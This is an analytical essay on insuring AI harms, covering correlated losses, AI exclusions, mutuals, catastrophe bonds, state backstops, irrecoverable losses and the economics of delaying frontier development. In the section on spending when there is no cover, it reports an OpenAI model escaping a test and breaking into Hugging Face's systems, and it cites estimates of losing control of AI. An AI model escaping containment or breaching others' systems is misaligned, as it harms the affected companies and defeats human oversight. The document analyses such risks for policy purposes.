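AI harms vary so much that some pass the five tests easily and others fail all of them.

| Condition | One company's chatbot promises refunds that the company doesn't offer | A widely used model fails in the same way everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Estimable probability | Yes, because testers can ask the chatbot thousands of questions | No, because there is no record of such failures |
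| Independent losses | Mostly, if the company's own set-up causes the error | No, because many customers claim at once |
| Bounded maximum | Yes, roughly the refunds promised before someone notices | No obvious limit |
| Observable care | Partly, through tests and inspections | Barely, since outsiders see little of how developers work |
| Affordable premium | Yes | Probably not |

Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal made the airline honour it, at a cost of 812 Canadian dollars. CSIS compares this with a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and concludes that AI losses have no stable average. The comparison exaggerates the problem because it mixes a chatbot's error with a crime and a copyright dispute. An insurer that sold separate policies for wrong answers, fraud and copyright would face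 a narrower range of losses on each.

Estimating probabilities is harder for AI than for older technologies because past claims go out of date so quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's claims come from rather different systems. The paper suggests that insurers test a customer's current system instead. That works for common errors, but 1,000 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests must resemble real use.

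Insurers also know little about how much care their customers take. Nearly half of the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, yet in a separate survey only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Insurers may be unable to get the information at all for the most capable models. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

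### A thousand policies on one model

Independence of losses matters more than the other conditions because pooling does not work without it. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 one-year policies, and each customer has a 1% chance of losing $1 million. In one version, each customer's failure has its own cause. In the other, all 1,000 customers use the same model, which has a 1% chance of failing for everyone. For the last row of the table, investors want an 8% return on the money the insurer holds beyond its expected claims.

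| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation of claims | $3.1 million | $99.5 million |
| Money needed to pay all claims in 99.5% of years | $19 million | $1,000 million |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | $10,720 | $89,200 |

If failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If all customers share one fault, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. Selling more policies makes total claims more predictable only when failures are independent. With 10,000 customers, the standard deviation then falls from 31% of expected claims to 10%, but with a shared fault it stays at about ten times expected claims because all the customers claim at once.

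The $89,200 premium is almost nine times the expected loss. A dollar of cover costs about 9 cents instead of 1 cent, so the customer would do better to buy any damage-limiting measure that saves a dollar for less than 9 cents.

Real customers fall between these extremes, since they use the same model for different purposes. But even a small shared risk can leave an insurer unable to pay its claims. Suppose each customer has a 0.9% chance of a failure of its own, and there is a 0.1% chance that the model fails for all of them. Expected claims are still about $10 million, but the standard deviation is about $31 million, ten times as high as in the independent case. To survive 99.5% of years, an insurer would need only $18 million, slightly less than if all the failures were independent, because the shared failure falls within the 0.5% of years that this standard excludes. The European capital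 rule uses the same percentage, so an insurer could comply with it and still leave 98% of what it owed unpaid after a shared failure.

Three companies already supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. In ordinary software, a single fault has already spread widely. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) recounts how a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in July 2024.

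### The market in late 2026

Most insurance against AI losses is unintended. Insurers wrote businesses' general liability, professional liability and cyber policies without AI in mind, and because the wording doesn't mention AI, the policies may well cover losses it causes. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that as of March 2026 it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Trout's employer has an interest in the gap looking large, but Rosanes (2026) also reported in September, in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, that most insurers' policies were still silent. Customers with silent cover find out whether they are insured only when they make a claim, and perhaps only in court.

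In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
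- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate section on products and completed work.

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the definition of generative AI is broad and includes any model trained on data that can create text, images, audio, video or code. Some insurers have gone further. W.R. Berkley's wording, for example, excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff's complaint mentioned AI.

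According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, mostly using the ISO forms, and state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. An insurer that files for an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, obtained permission but says it has no current plans to act on it. Jergler reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the forms until policies came up for renewal. That month, ISO's parent company confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

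The Geneva Association also compared 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, it found cover available in 13, limited in nine and excluded in 90. This count overstates the gaps in cover because a business needs only one policy to cover each loss, and would not expect an employment policy, for example, to pay for patent infringement. CSIS nevertheless treats the comparison as a map of the gaps. More worryingly, general liability policies provide some of the 13, including cover for injury and property damage, which CG 40 47 would remove.

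Specialist insurers explicitly cover AI losses, but in much smaller amounts. Armilla provides up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level. For systems it can test, this largely solves the problem of estimating the probability of a loss. AXA XL covers companies that build or run their own generative models but not those that use someone else's, such as ChatGPT. Companies that use someone else's model are the most likely to suffer a failure that affects many companies at once.

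The largest reported policy for an AI developer is OpenAI's, which covers up to $300 million. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber risk. They may well be right about claims such as Air Canada's. More data and competition would lower the price of cover for independent losses, but losses among customers of the same model would still be correlated.

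### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus for its initial public offering, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns that a severe AI incident could do more harm than any one insurer, or all insurers together, would have the money or knowledge to cover (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The company also describes advanced AI developed without adequate safeguards as a possible source of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

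A warning of this kind is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because companies have to tell investors about their risks and have good legal reasons to leave nothing out. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages, about a third of the document. The statement about capacity is easier to check, and it fits what insurers are offering. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to manage, with some strain, catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and very little beyond that.

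Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has promised some customers indemnities without a cap, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic could easily afford the settlement, but a $500 billion loss would be far beyond its means. It has about $131 billion on hand, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, though it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing.

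### Mutuals and catastrophe bonds

Several proposals would cover losses too large for ordinary insurers. AI developers could form a mutual, pay into its fund, and pay more if a claim exhausted the fund. Afroze bases a version on the clubs that shipowners have run since 1855, which now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs share any claim above $10 million among themselves and have reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, for claims up to $3.1 billion. Afroze proposes separate AI pools for finance, healthcare and human resources. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of any claim, all the pools together would pay the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. The pool would pay victims without requiring them to prove fault, then recover the money from any member that had been negligent.

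When members of a mutual share a large loss, the one that caused it pays only part of the bill, which weakens its incentive to prevent such losses. Afroze thinks mutuals avoid moral hazard because everyone pays. Suppose five developers share claims equally, and one of them cuts its chance of causing a $10 billion loss by one percentage point. Expected claims fall by $100 million, but that developer saves only $20 million and the other four together save $80 million. A mutual therefore encourages prevention only if the other members act on their stronger incentive by inspecting one another and charging careless members more. Afroze's plan does tie contributions to safety practices, but AI developers may be reluctant to let competitors examine their systems. Also, if all five had the same fault, the mutual would have no unaffected member to draw on.

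Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them interest each year, and if a specified disaster happens, the money goes towards the losses and the investors don't get it back. The proposal in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that as compensation for the risk, on top of the 2% itself. The developer would pay

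2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350–500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, this could grow to $3–5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is only 1% of a $500 billion loss. Investors might also dislike losing money on the bonds just as a disaster sent AI shares down.

To encourage prevention, what each developer pays for the bonds would depend on an independent safety index. But a 30% discount on $10 million is only $3 million a year, and AI Frontiers says developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. The audits needed to build the index would probably encourage prevention more than the discount would. Trout and colleagues add that somebody still has to assess the risk before investors will buy the bonds, so the bonds can't replace insurers' work.

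A bond's payment terms affect the developer's incentive to limit damage. If the bond pays whatever damages a court awards, limiting the damage saves the investors' money. If it pays a fixed sum for a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, the developer keeps everything that damage limitation saves. The disadvantage of a fixed sum is that the event might cause little harm, or harm might occur without the event.

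### State backstops and the Price-Anderson scheme

A government can promise to pay losses above a set level. On its own, such a promise shifts those losses to taxpayers and gives nobody a reason to be more careful. Trout and colleagues reply that taxpayers carry these losses anyway, because no government can credibly refuse to help after a disaster. Promising in advance lets the government set conditions, such as premiums or security requirements, that could affect prevention.

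A backstop might also reduce the total loss, which insurance normally doesn't do. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which deaths and destroyed property accounted for $56 billion. Much of the rest came from frightened consumers, but insurers added to the losses by withdrawing coverage. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans, so planes stayed on the ground and construction stopped. A backstop that kept insurers in the market after an AI disaster would limit this secondary damage. Nobody has separated the effect of the insurers' withdrawal in 2001 from the effect of fear, so it is hard to say how much loss a backstop would prevent.

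The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which divides the cost of an American nuclear accident among insurers, reactor operators and the government. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million. All operators then contribute, regardless of which one had the accident. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules in force since October 2023 allow a charge of about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion for some 95 reactors. Trout and colleagues put the operators' share at up to about $13 billion, which seems out of date. Beyond these two layers, the law limits the operators' liability and leaves further compensation to Congress.

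After a $10 billion accident, insurers would pay $0.5 billion and the operators $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. After a $20 billion accident, the operators would pay their full $15 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $4.5 billion.

An operator with one reactor pays the same share as everyone else even if it caused the accident. If it lowers its chance of a $20 billion accident from 0.2% to 0.1%, the industry's expected bill falls by $15 million, but its own falls by only $158,000. The operator still has reason to be careful because it would lose its reactor, but nearly all the saving in liability goes to other operators. This helps explain why the industry wanted its own inspection body. Operators gain even less from limiting the damage of a large accident. Cutting the loss from $20 billion to $16 billion saves them nothing, because they still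 pay the full $15 billion.

CSIS favours a similar arrangement for AI, but notes that nuclear regulators deal with about a hundred reactors in known places, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. That would make it harder to decide which losses count as one event. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued until 2024 over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. Each developer would also have to contribute more. Five developers sharing $15 billion would owe $3 billion each, which Anthropic could pay but a start-up could not.

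### A tower of cover

These arrangements could be combined in what insurers call a tower, where each pays only after the one below it is exhausted. Trout and colleagues sketch a tower for frontier AI without fixing the amounts, so the amounts here are illustrative. The table shows who would pay for a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would cost $100 billion, and what each would save on average if someone halved either the probability or the loss.

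| Who pays | Payment after the disaster | Saving from halving the probability | Saving from halving the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $2.5 million | Nothing |
| Bond investors | $0.5 billion | $2.5 million | Nothing |
| Industry mutual | $19 billion | $95 million | Nothing |
| Government | $80 billion | $400 million | $500 million |

Halving the probability benefits everyone in the tower, though the government gets four-fifths of the saving. If the loss were halved instead, only the government would benefit, because a $50 billion disaster would still exhaust everyone else's cover. Private insurers and the mutual would therefore press developers for prevention, and might do so effectively if they could see what developers were doing. They would have no financial reason to ask developers to limit the damage from a disaster of this size. A government that agreed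 to pay for the top of the tower should therefore require or fund damage limitation itself.

### Spending when there is no cover

Losing insurance makes damage limitation much more valuable to a cautious firm. The most cautious developer in the earlier examples dropped its $5 million damage-limiting measure once it had full insurance at a fair price. Without insurance, the same measure raises the value of its position from $30.3 million to $81.9 million.

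How losing insurance affects prevention depends on the kind of insurance lost. Silent cover has never rewarded care with AI, because insurers did not know they were providing it. A firm that loses silent cover has more of its own money at stake, so a moderately cautious firm would probably spend more on prevention. The most cautious firms may still refuse to spend more, for the same reasons as any uninsured firm facing a very large loss. If insurers had been checking safeguards and charging less for good ones, losing the cover would instead remove a reason for prevention.

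The argument for putting more effort into limiting damage applies only to losses the firm could survive. If Anthropic had to pay for the damage, cutting a $50 billion disaster to $10 billion would save it $40 billion, but cutting a $500 billion disaster to $200 billion would save it nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

The firm must also be the one that pays for the damage. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer similar terms. Suppose a customer pays $2 million a year and a fault in the model costs it $50 million. The developer owes at most $2 million, so it saves nothing if the customer's loss is reduced to $10 million. People with no contract may have even less protection. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems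 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to strengthen shared defences, and CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed.

Exclusions matter most to the businesses that use AI. They can't retrain a model they didn't build, so they have little control over the probability that it fails. They can limit the damage by keeping backups, training staff to work without the model, arranging a second supplier, or using AI for fewer tasks. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they were worried about errors. For a customer without insurance, a tested backup may now be more worth buying than it was when a policy would have paid for the lost data. But a customer with $5 million in assets gains nothing by cutting a $50 million loss to $10 million,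 because either loss would bankrupt it. Small businesses will therefore underspend on protection against the failures most likely to ruin them.

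## Failures that cannot be repaired or compensated

A failure is *irrecoverable* if neither repair nor payment can make good the loss. An AI agent that deletes a hospital's billing records causes a recoverable loss, because a payout lets the hospital hire people to rebuild them. If the agent orders a fatal dose for a patient, the loss is irrecoverable, because a payout may support the family but no amount of money can bring the patient back. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to repair anything or receive a payment.

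### Insuring what money cannot replace

Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers losses that have a market price. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, extended it to things their owners can't replace, such as family photographs, good health or the life of a spouse. They give a person two utility functions, u_K(w) for someone who still has the thing and u_L(w) for someone who has lost it. The second is lower at every level of wealth. At a fair price, the person buys cover until

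u_L′(w_L) = u_K′(w_K)

where w_L is wealth after the loss and w_K is wealth if the loss doesn't happen. An extra dollar is then equally useful in both cases.

Insurance is worth buying only if the loss makes money more valuable to the buyer, and a loss can cause great suffering without doing that. A household that loses an earner needs to replace the income and pay for a funeral. But the death of a young child usually reduces a household's expenses, and Cook and Graham conclude that the household's demand for life insurance on the child would be negative.

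Prevention can be worth a good deal to someone who would pay nothing for insurance. Suppose a person with $100,000 has a 10% chance of losing something irreplaceable. If the loss doesn't change how useful money is, they buy no insurance. If the loss halves the usefulness of money (utility is u_K = 2 ln w if they keep the thing and u_L = ln w if they lose it, with w in thousands of dollars), they would choose a bet at fair odds that leaves them about $47,400 poorer if the loss happens and about $5,300 richer if it doesn't. They would still pay about $2,400 to cut the probability of the loss from 10% to 9%.

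At $2,400 per percentage point, preventing one loss is worth about $240,000. That is well above the $90,000 this person would pay as a ransom to get the thing back, and far below the $9.9 million that would fully compensate them for losing it. Cook and Graham prove that, for people who can insure or bet at fair odds, the value of prevention always lies between the ransom and full compensation. There may be no sum that fully compensates for a death, but the value of a small reduction in the risk is still finite, and people don't bankrupt themselves to be perfectly safe.

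If courts made a developer pay $9.9 million for each such loss, the developer would spend more on safety than the potential victims think it is worth. The potential victims would also pay, through higher prices, for insurance they would never have bought. Cook and Graham conclude that full compensation for irreplaceable losses is inefficient.

### Jones's estimate for extinction

After extinction, an extra dollar is worth nothing. In Cook and Graham's terms u_L′ is zero, so no insurance is worth buying at any price, and a compensation fund, a catastrophe bond or a court award is equally useless. The value of prevention depends instead on fear of ruin, described earlier for one person facing death. The economist Charles Jones applies the same idea to a whole country in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

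The model has two periods. In the first, people divide their income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk from AI. At the end of that period, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If they survive, they enjoy the rest of their lives, whose utility is V. They choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where β discounts the future slightly. The best choice satisfies

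s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. The *effectiveness* η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. v is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones first puts deliberately low numbers into this formula. Effectiveness is 0.01, so that 1% more spending lowers the risk by a hundredth of 1% of its size. The risk is 1%. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, and consumption per person is about $56,000, so v is about 180. The result is

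0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

or 1.8% of GDP. This places no value on future generations.

For the fuller calculation Jones needs a curve, and chooses one with a floor, like the curves in the worked example earlier:

δ(x) = δ₀[(1 − φ) + φe^(−ax)]

In the baseline, the risk without any spending, δ₀, is 1%. Half of it can be removed (φ = 0.5), and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. Any catastrophe would come after ten years. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, and the best share averaged 8.1%.

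The share depends heavily on the value placed on a life. Halving that value to $5 million has the same effect as halving the risk, and again gives 8.3%. If only a fifth of the risk can be removed, the share is 5.9%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. More effective spending can lower the share, because less money is then enough. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the share is 12.5%.

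The best amount to spend is zero when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Jones gives a rule of thumb that multiplies three factors: the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the first dollar isn't worth spending. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3. The best amount to spend was zero in about a third of the simulations.

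### A problem with the percentages

These results, from a draft of March 2025, are inconsistent with the model's inputs. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but compares the value of a life with only one year's sacrifice.

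Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. With a 1% risk, the first dollar then buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero, as it would be in most of the simulations. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The published figures of 8.3% and 15.8% of GDP a year are correct for larger risks of 5% and 10%, respectively. The 1.8% from the simpler calculation is a ten-year total of about $1,000 per person, or 0.18% of GDP a year.

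Jones's conclusion still holds for people who think the risk is greater than 1%, or who care about more than their own lives. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, though the survey wasn't limited to the next ten years. If people value one future generation, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 5% of GDP a year even at a 1% risk. In the version published later in 2025, Jones still holds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and counts only people now alive should probably not rely on that claim.

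Shulman and Thornley also use ordinary cost-benefit analysis in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They combine published estimates of the risks over the next century (10% from AI, 5% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics) and assume that the danger is the same in every decade. That gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They look for specific measures that remove a lot of risk for their cost. Such a measure can be well worth funding even where Jones's broad programme, at its assumed effectiveness, is not.

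Jones's "mitigation" is prevention in the economists' sense, because it lowers only the probability of extinction. The model has no damage limitation, because either everyone lives or everyone dies. In practice, money could go to refuges that let a few people survive and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley treat refuges as a separate kind of purchase, since refuges do little for most people now alive but could matter greatly for later generations. A government that counts only its present citizens would therefore put nearly all its money into prevention, while one that also values the distant future has a reason to pay for refuges.

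### The worked example with irrecoverable failures

Most failures are less final than extinction, and a developer usually faces a mixture of recoverable and irrecoverable ones. The worked example can include both. At the highest stakes considered there, a failure cost $10,000 million without protection, and no amount of spending could reduce its probability below 2%. Suppose that one failure in ten is irrecoverable and costs $100,000 million, equivalent to 10,000 deaths at $10 million a life. Damage limitation does nothing to reduce this cost. The figure represents what people would pay to avoid the loss, since no payment would undo it.

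The developer, or a government acting for everyone affected, now minimises

x + y + p(x) × [0.9L(y) + 0.1 × 100,000]

The table compares the best plans, in millions of dollars.

| | All failures recoverable | One in ten irrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 53.1 | 80.0 |
| Damage limitation | 65.4 | 54.1 |
| Probability of failure | 2.56% | 2.15% |
| Remaining expected loss | 91.2 | 293.3 |
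| Total cost | 209.7 | 427.4 |

Spending on prevention rises by half, and spending on damage limitation falls by about a sixth. About $4 million of that fall is because damage limitation now helps in only nine failures out of ten. The other $7 million is because the extra prevention makes failures rarer, leaving less damage to limit. A developer that ignored the irrecoverable failures and kept to its old plan would raise the total cost by about $29 million.

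The best plan still leaves an expected loss of $293 million. About $200 million of that is out of reach of both kinds of spending, because the probability can't fall below 2% and one failure in ten then costs $100,000 million:

0.02 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 200

This problem gets worse as the potential loss grows. If an irrecoverable failure cost ten times as much, the developer would spend about $121 million on prevention and could do nothing about $2,000 million of the remaining expected loss of about $2,100 million. The problem is worse still when losses have no known upper limit, which the next section covers.

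### Reducing exposure

If neither prevention nor damage limitation can reduce the expected loss any further, the developer can still use the system less, use it for fewer things, or wait. Each option reduces exposure but gives up benefits that the system would have brought.

Suppose the developer can divide the system's uses into four parts that each carry a quarter of the risk and earn $600 million, $300 million, $150 million and $50 million. Each part adds about $73 million to the expected loss. The fourth earns less than that, so the developer should drop it. Because it can then expect fewer failures, it should also cut spending on prevention from $80 million to $75 million and on damage limitation from $54 million to $43 million. Altogether, costs fall by about $75 million and earnings fall by $50 million.

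Different uses of a system seldom carry equal risk. A developer could remove an agent's access to hospital prescriptions but keep its access to hospital parking, which would eliminate most of the risk and only a small part of the income. The calculation also assumes that the danger comes from using the system. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) distinguishes that danger, which lasts as long as a model is running, from the danger of creating a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. Using a model less reduces only the first danger.

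Delay on its own may not help with either. As Gan points out, a slower developer takes the same steps to the same final model, so the steps are just as dangerous, and it runs models for more months along the way, which adds danger. Delay makes people safer if somebody uses the time to find better protection, which in the worked example would mean research that lowers the 2% floor.

Gan's model shows how much depends on that research. It covers a period in which AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI. Gan assumes a 75% chance of losing control if development runs at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below about 1% and allows development to finish no more than a year late. Without new safety research, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so the risk would have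 to be halved almost six times. Under Gan's central estimate of research productivity, each halving would take 2.9 months if a developer put all its computing power into safety research.

One plan that works is to do safety research first and then develop the models on the original schedule, up to a year late. The developer's computing power quadruples in that year, so it can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if research is only about as productive as the plan requires. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years, including all of the value from the first two. If research is as productive as the central estimate, seven and a half months of safety research is enough to keep both promises, and customers lose only 4.1%. Nobody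 has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so a regulator would have to choose the length of the delay without knowing how much it would reduce the risk.

### Waiting to learn

Delay can also be useful because people find out more about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a new technology that grows faster than the old one and that any part of the economy can adopt. There is some chance that it will turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it won't be able to go back. In their numerical example

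- the chance that the technology is dangerous at all is 20%
- if it is, the harm takes 20 years to appear on average
- half the industries using it by then are stuck with it
- the harm in each is between one and five times what the industry produces with it

An industry should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck. In the first year, the chance of the harm appearing and trapping a given industry is 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5%. As years pass without trouble, people become more confident that the technology is safe, and the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The least dangerous industries therefore adopt first, and the others follow at an increasing pace. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

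Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, but only when the harm exceeds the benefit. They assume that the harm grows with the technology's abilities and that an industry that is stuck suffers it forever. At the start, the harm to the most dangerous industry from being stuck would equal about 336 years of its present output with the slower growth rate, and about 2,050 years with the faster one. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of their total value. In industries where the harm would be small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

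Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since an industry that could do great damage to others may face little harm itself. Keeping the most dangerous industries from using the technology until it has a safer record can correct the order, whereas a uniform tax can only slow adoption.

The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution. Their disaster destroys output but leaves people alive, so it is milder than Jones's. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. That may be reasonable for some misuses, but the faults of AI agents described in earlier sections were discovered because people were running the agents. If people learn more from small trials than from waiting, a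 few early users are valuable, and Acemoglu and Lensman admit that this could change their results. Faster adoption could also be best if regulation prevented the harmful uses.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by scaling up a technology, which may do irreversible harm, and by waiting, which is safer but postpones the gains. They recommend that the regulator limit how fast the technology can grow and adjust the limit as evidence comes in. They prove that such a limit gives the best worst-case guarantee however people learn. A regulator could therefore use it without first settling whether scaling up or waiting would teach more.

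### Who loses by waiting

The household in Acemoglu and Lensman's model lives for ever, so it can wait for the benefits of AI, but actual people may die before those benefits arrive. This concern is central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compares developing AI far beyond human abilities to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

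The disagreement is over how much delay would reduce the risk, as a much simpler calculation than Bostrom's shows. Suppose 0.8% of the people alive today die each year, and advanced AI would save half of them. Each year of delay would then lead to the deaths of 0.4% of the population, so delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.4 percentage points a year. With Gan's numbers, a delay of up to a year removes 67 percentage points, so waiting is easily worthwhile. If the whole risk is 1%, as in Jones's baseline, a year's delay would have to remove more than two-fifths of it. The people AI saved would also be older than average and have fewer years to gain, so a somewhat smaller reduction in risk could justify delay.

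Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the loss of future generations, and its introduction acknowledges that judging which timing is best overall would require weighing other important factors. Someone who counts future people would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk, provided the benefits of AI eventually arrive.

According to the paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best plan under many assumptions is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Safety researchers could then study the system they need to make safe. But if creating the system is itself dangerous, as in Gan's model, the pause comes after the most dangerous step.

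### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic has recently tried a small version of such a delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow the growth of their models' abilities. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He considered current models worth studying and thought an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

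On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the statement, quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic will use the time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its ...". (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run it.) Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that make models more capable. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

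ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had led to the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. He called six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a complete stop, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits.

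The announcement both delays the training and moves staff to safety work. The delay reduces exposure, since nobody can lose control of a model that doesn't exist, and moving staff puts more effort into prevention. Gan's analysis suggests that moving staff matters more, because without it the same model would arrive six weeks later and be just as dangerous. The delay doesn't reduce any danger from running the models that Anthropic already sells.

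The delay's effect is probably modest. Gan's central estimate is that six weeks of safety research with all of a developer's computing power would make later models about 28% less dangerous, but Anthropic is still using much of its computing power to serve customers. To gain even the one extra year that Amodei hoped for in September, the company would have to extend the delay by about eight more six-week periods.

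## When the size of the worst loss is unknown

The worked examples so far have assigned a number to the loss from a failure. Nobody can estimate that loss with much confidence for AI systems whose abilities are still growing. If the worst loss could be thousands of times the usual one, the average loss depends mostly on events that nobody has seen, which changes the comparison between prevention and damage limitation.

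### Large, irrecoverable and heavy-tailed losses

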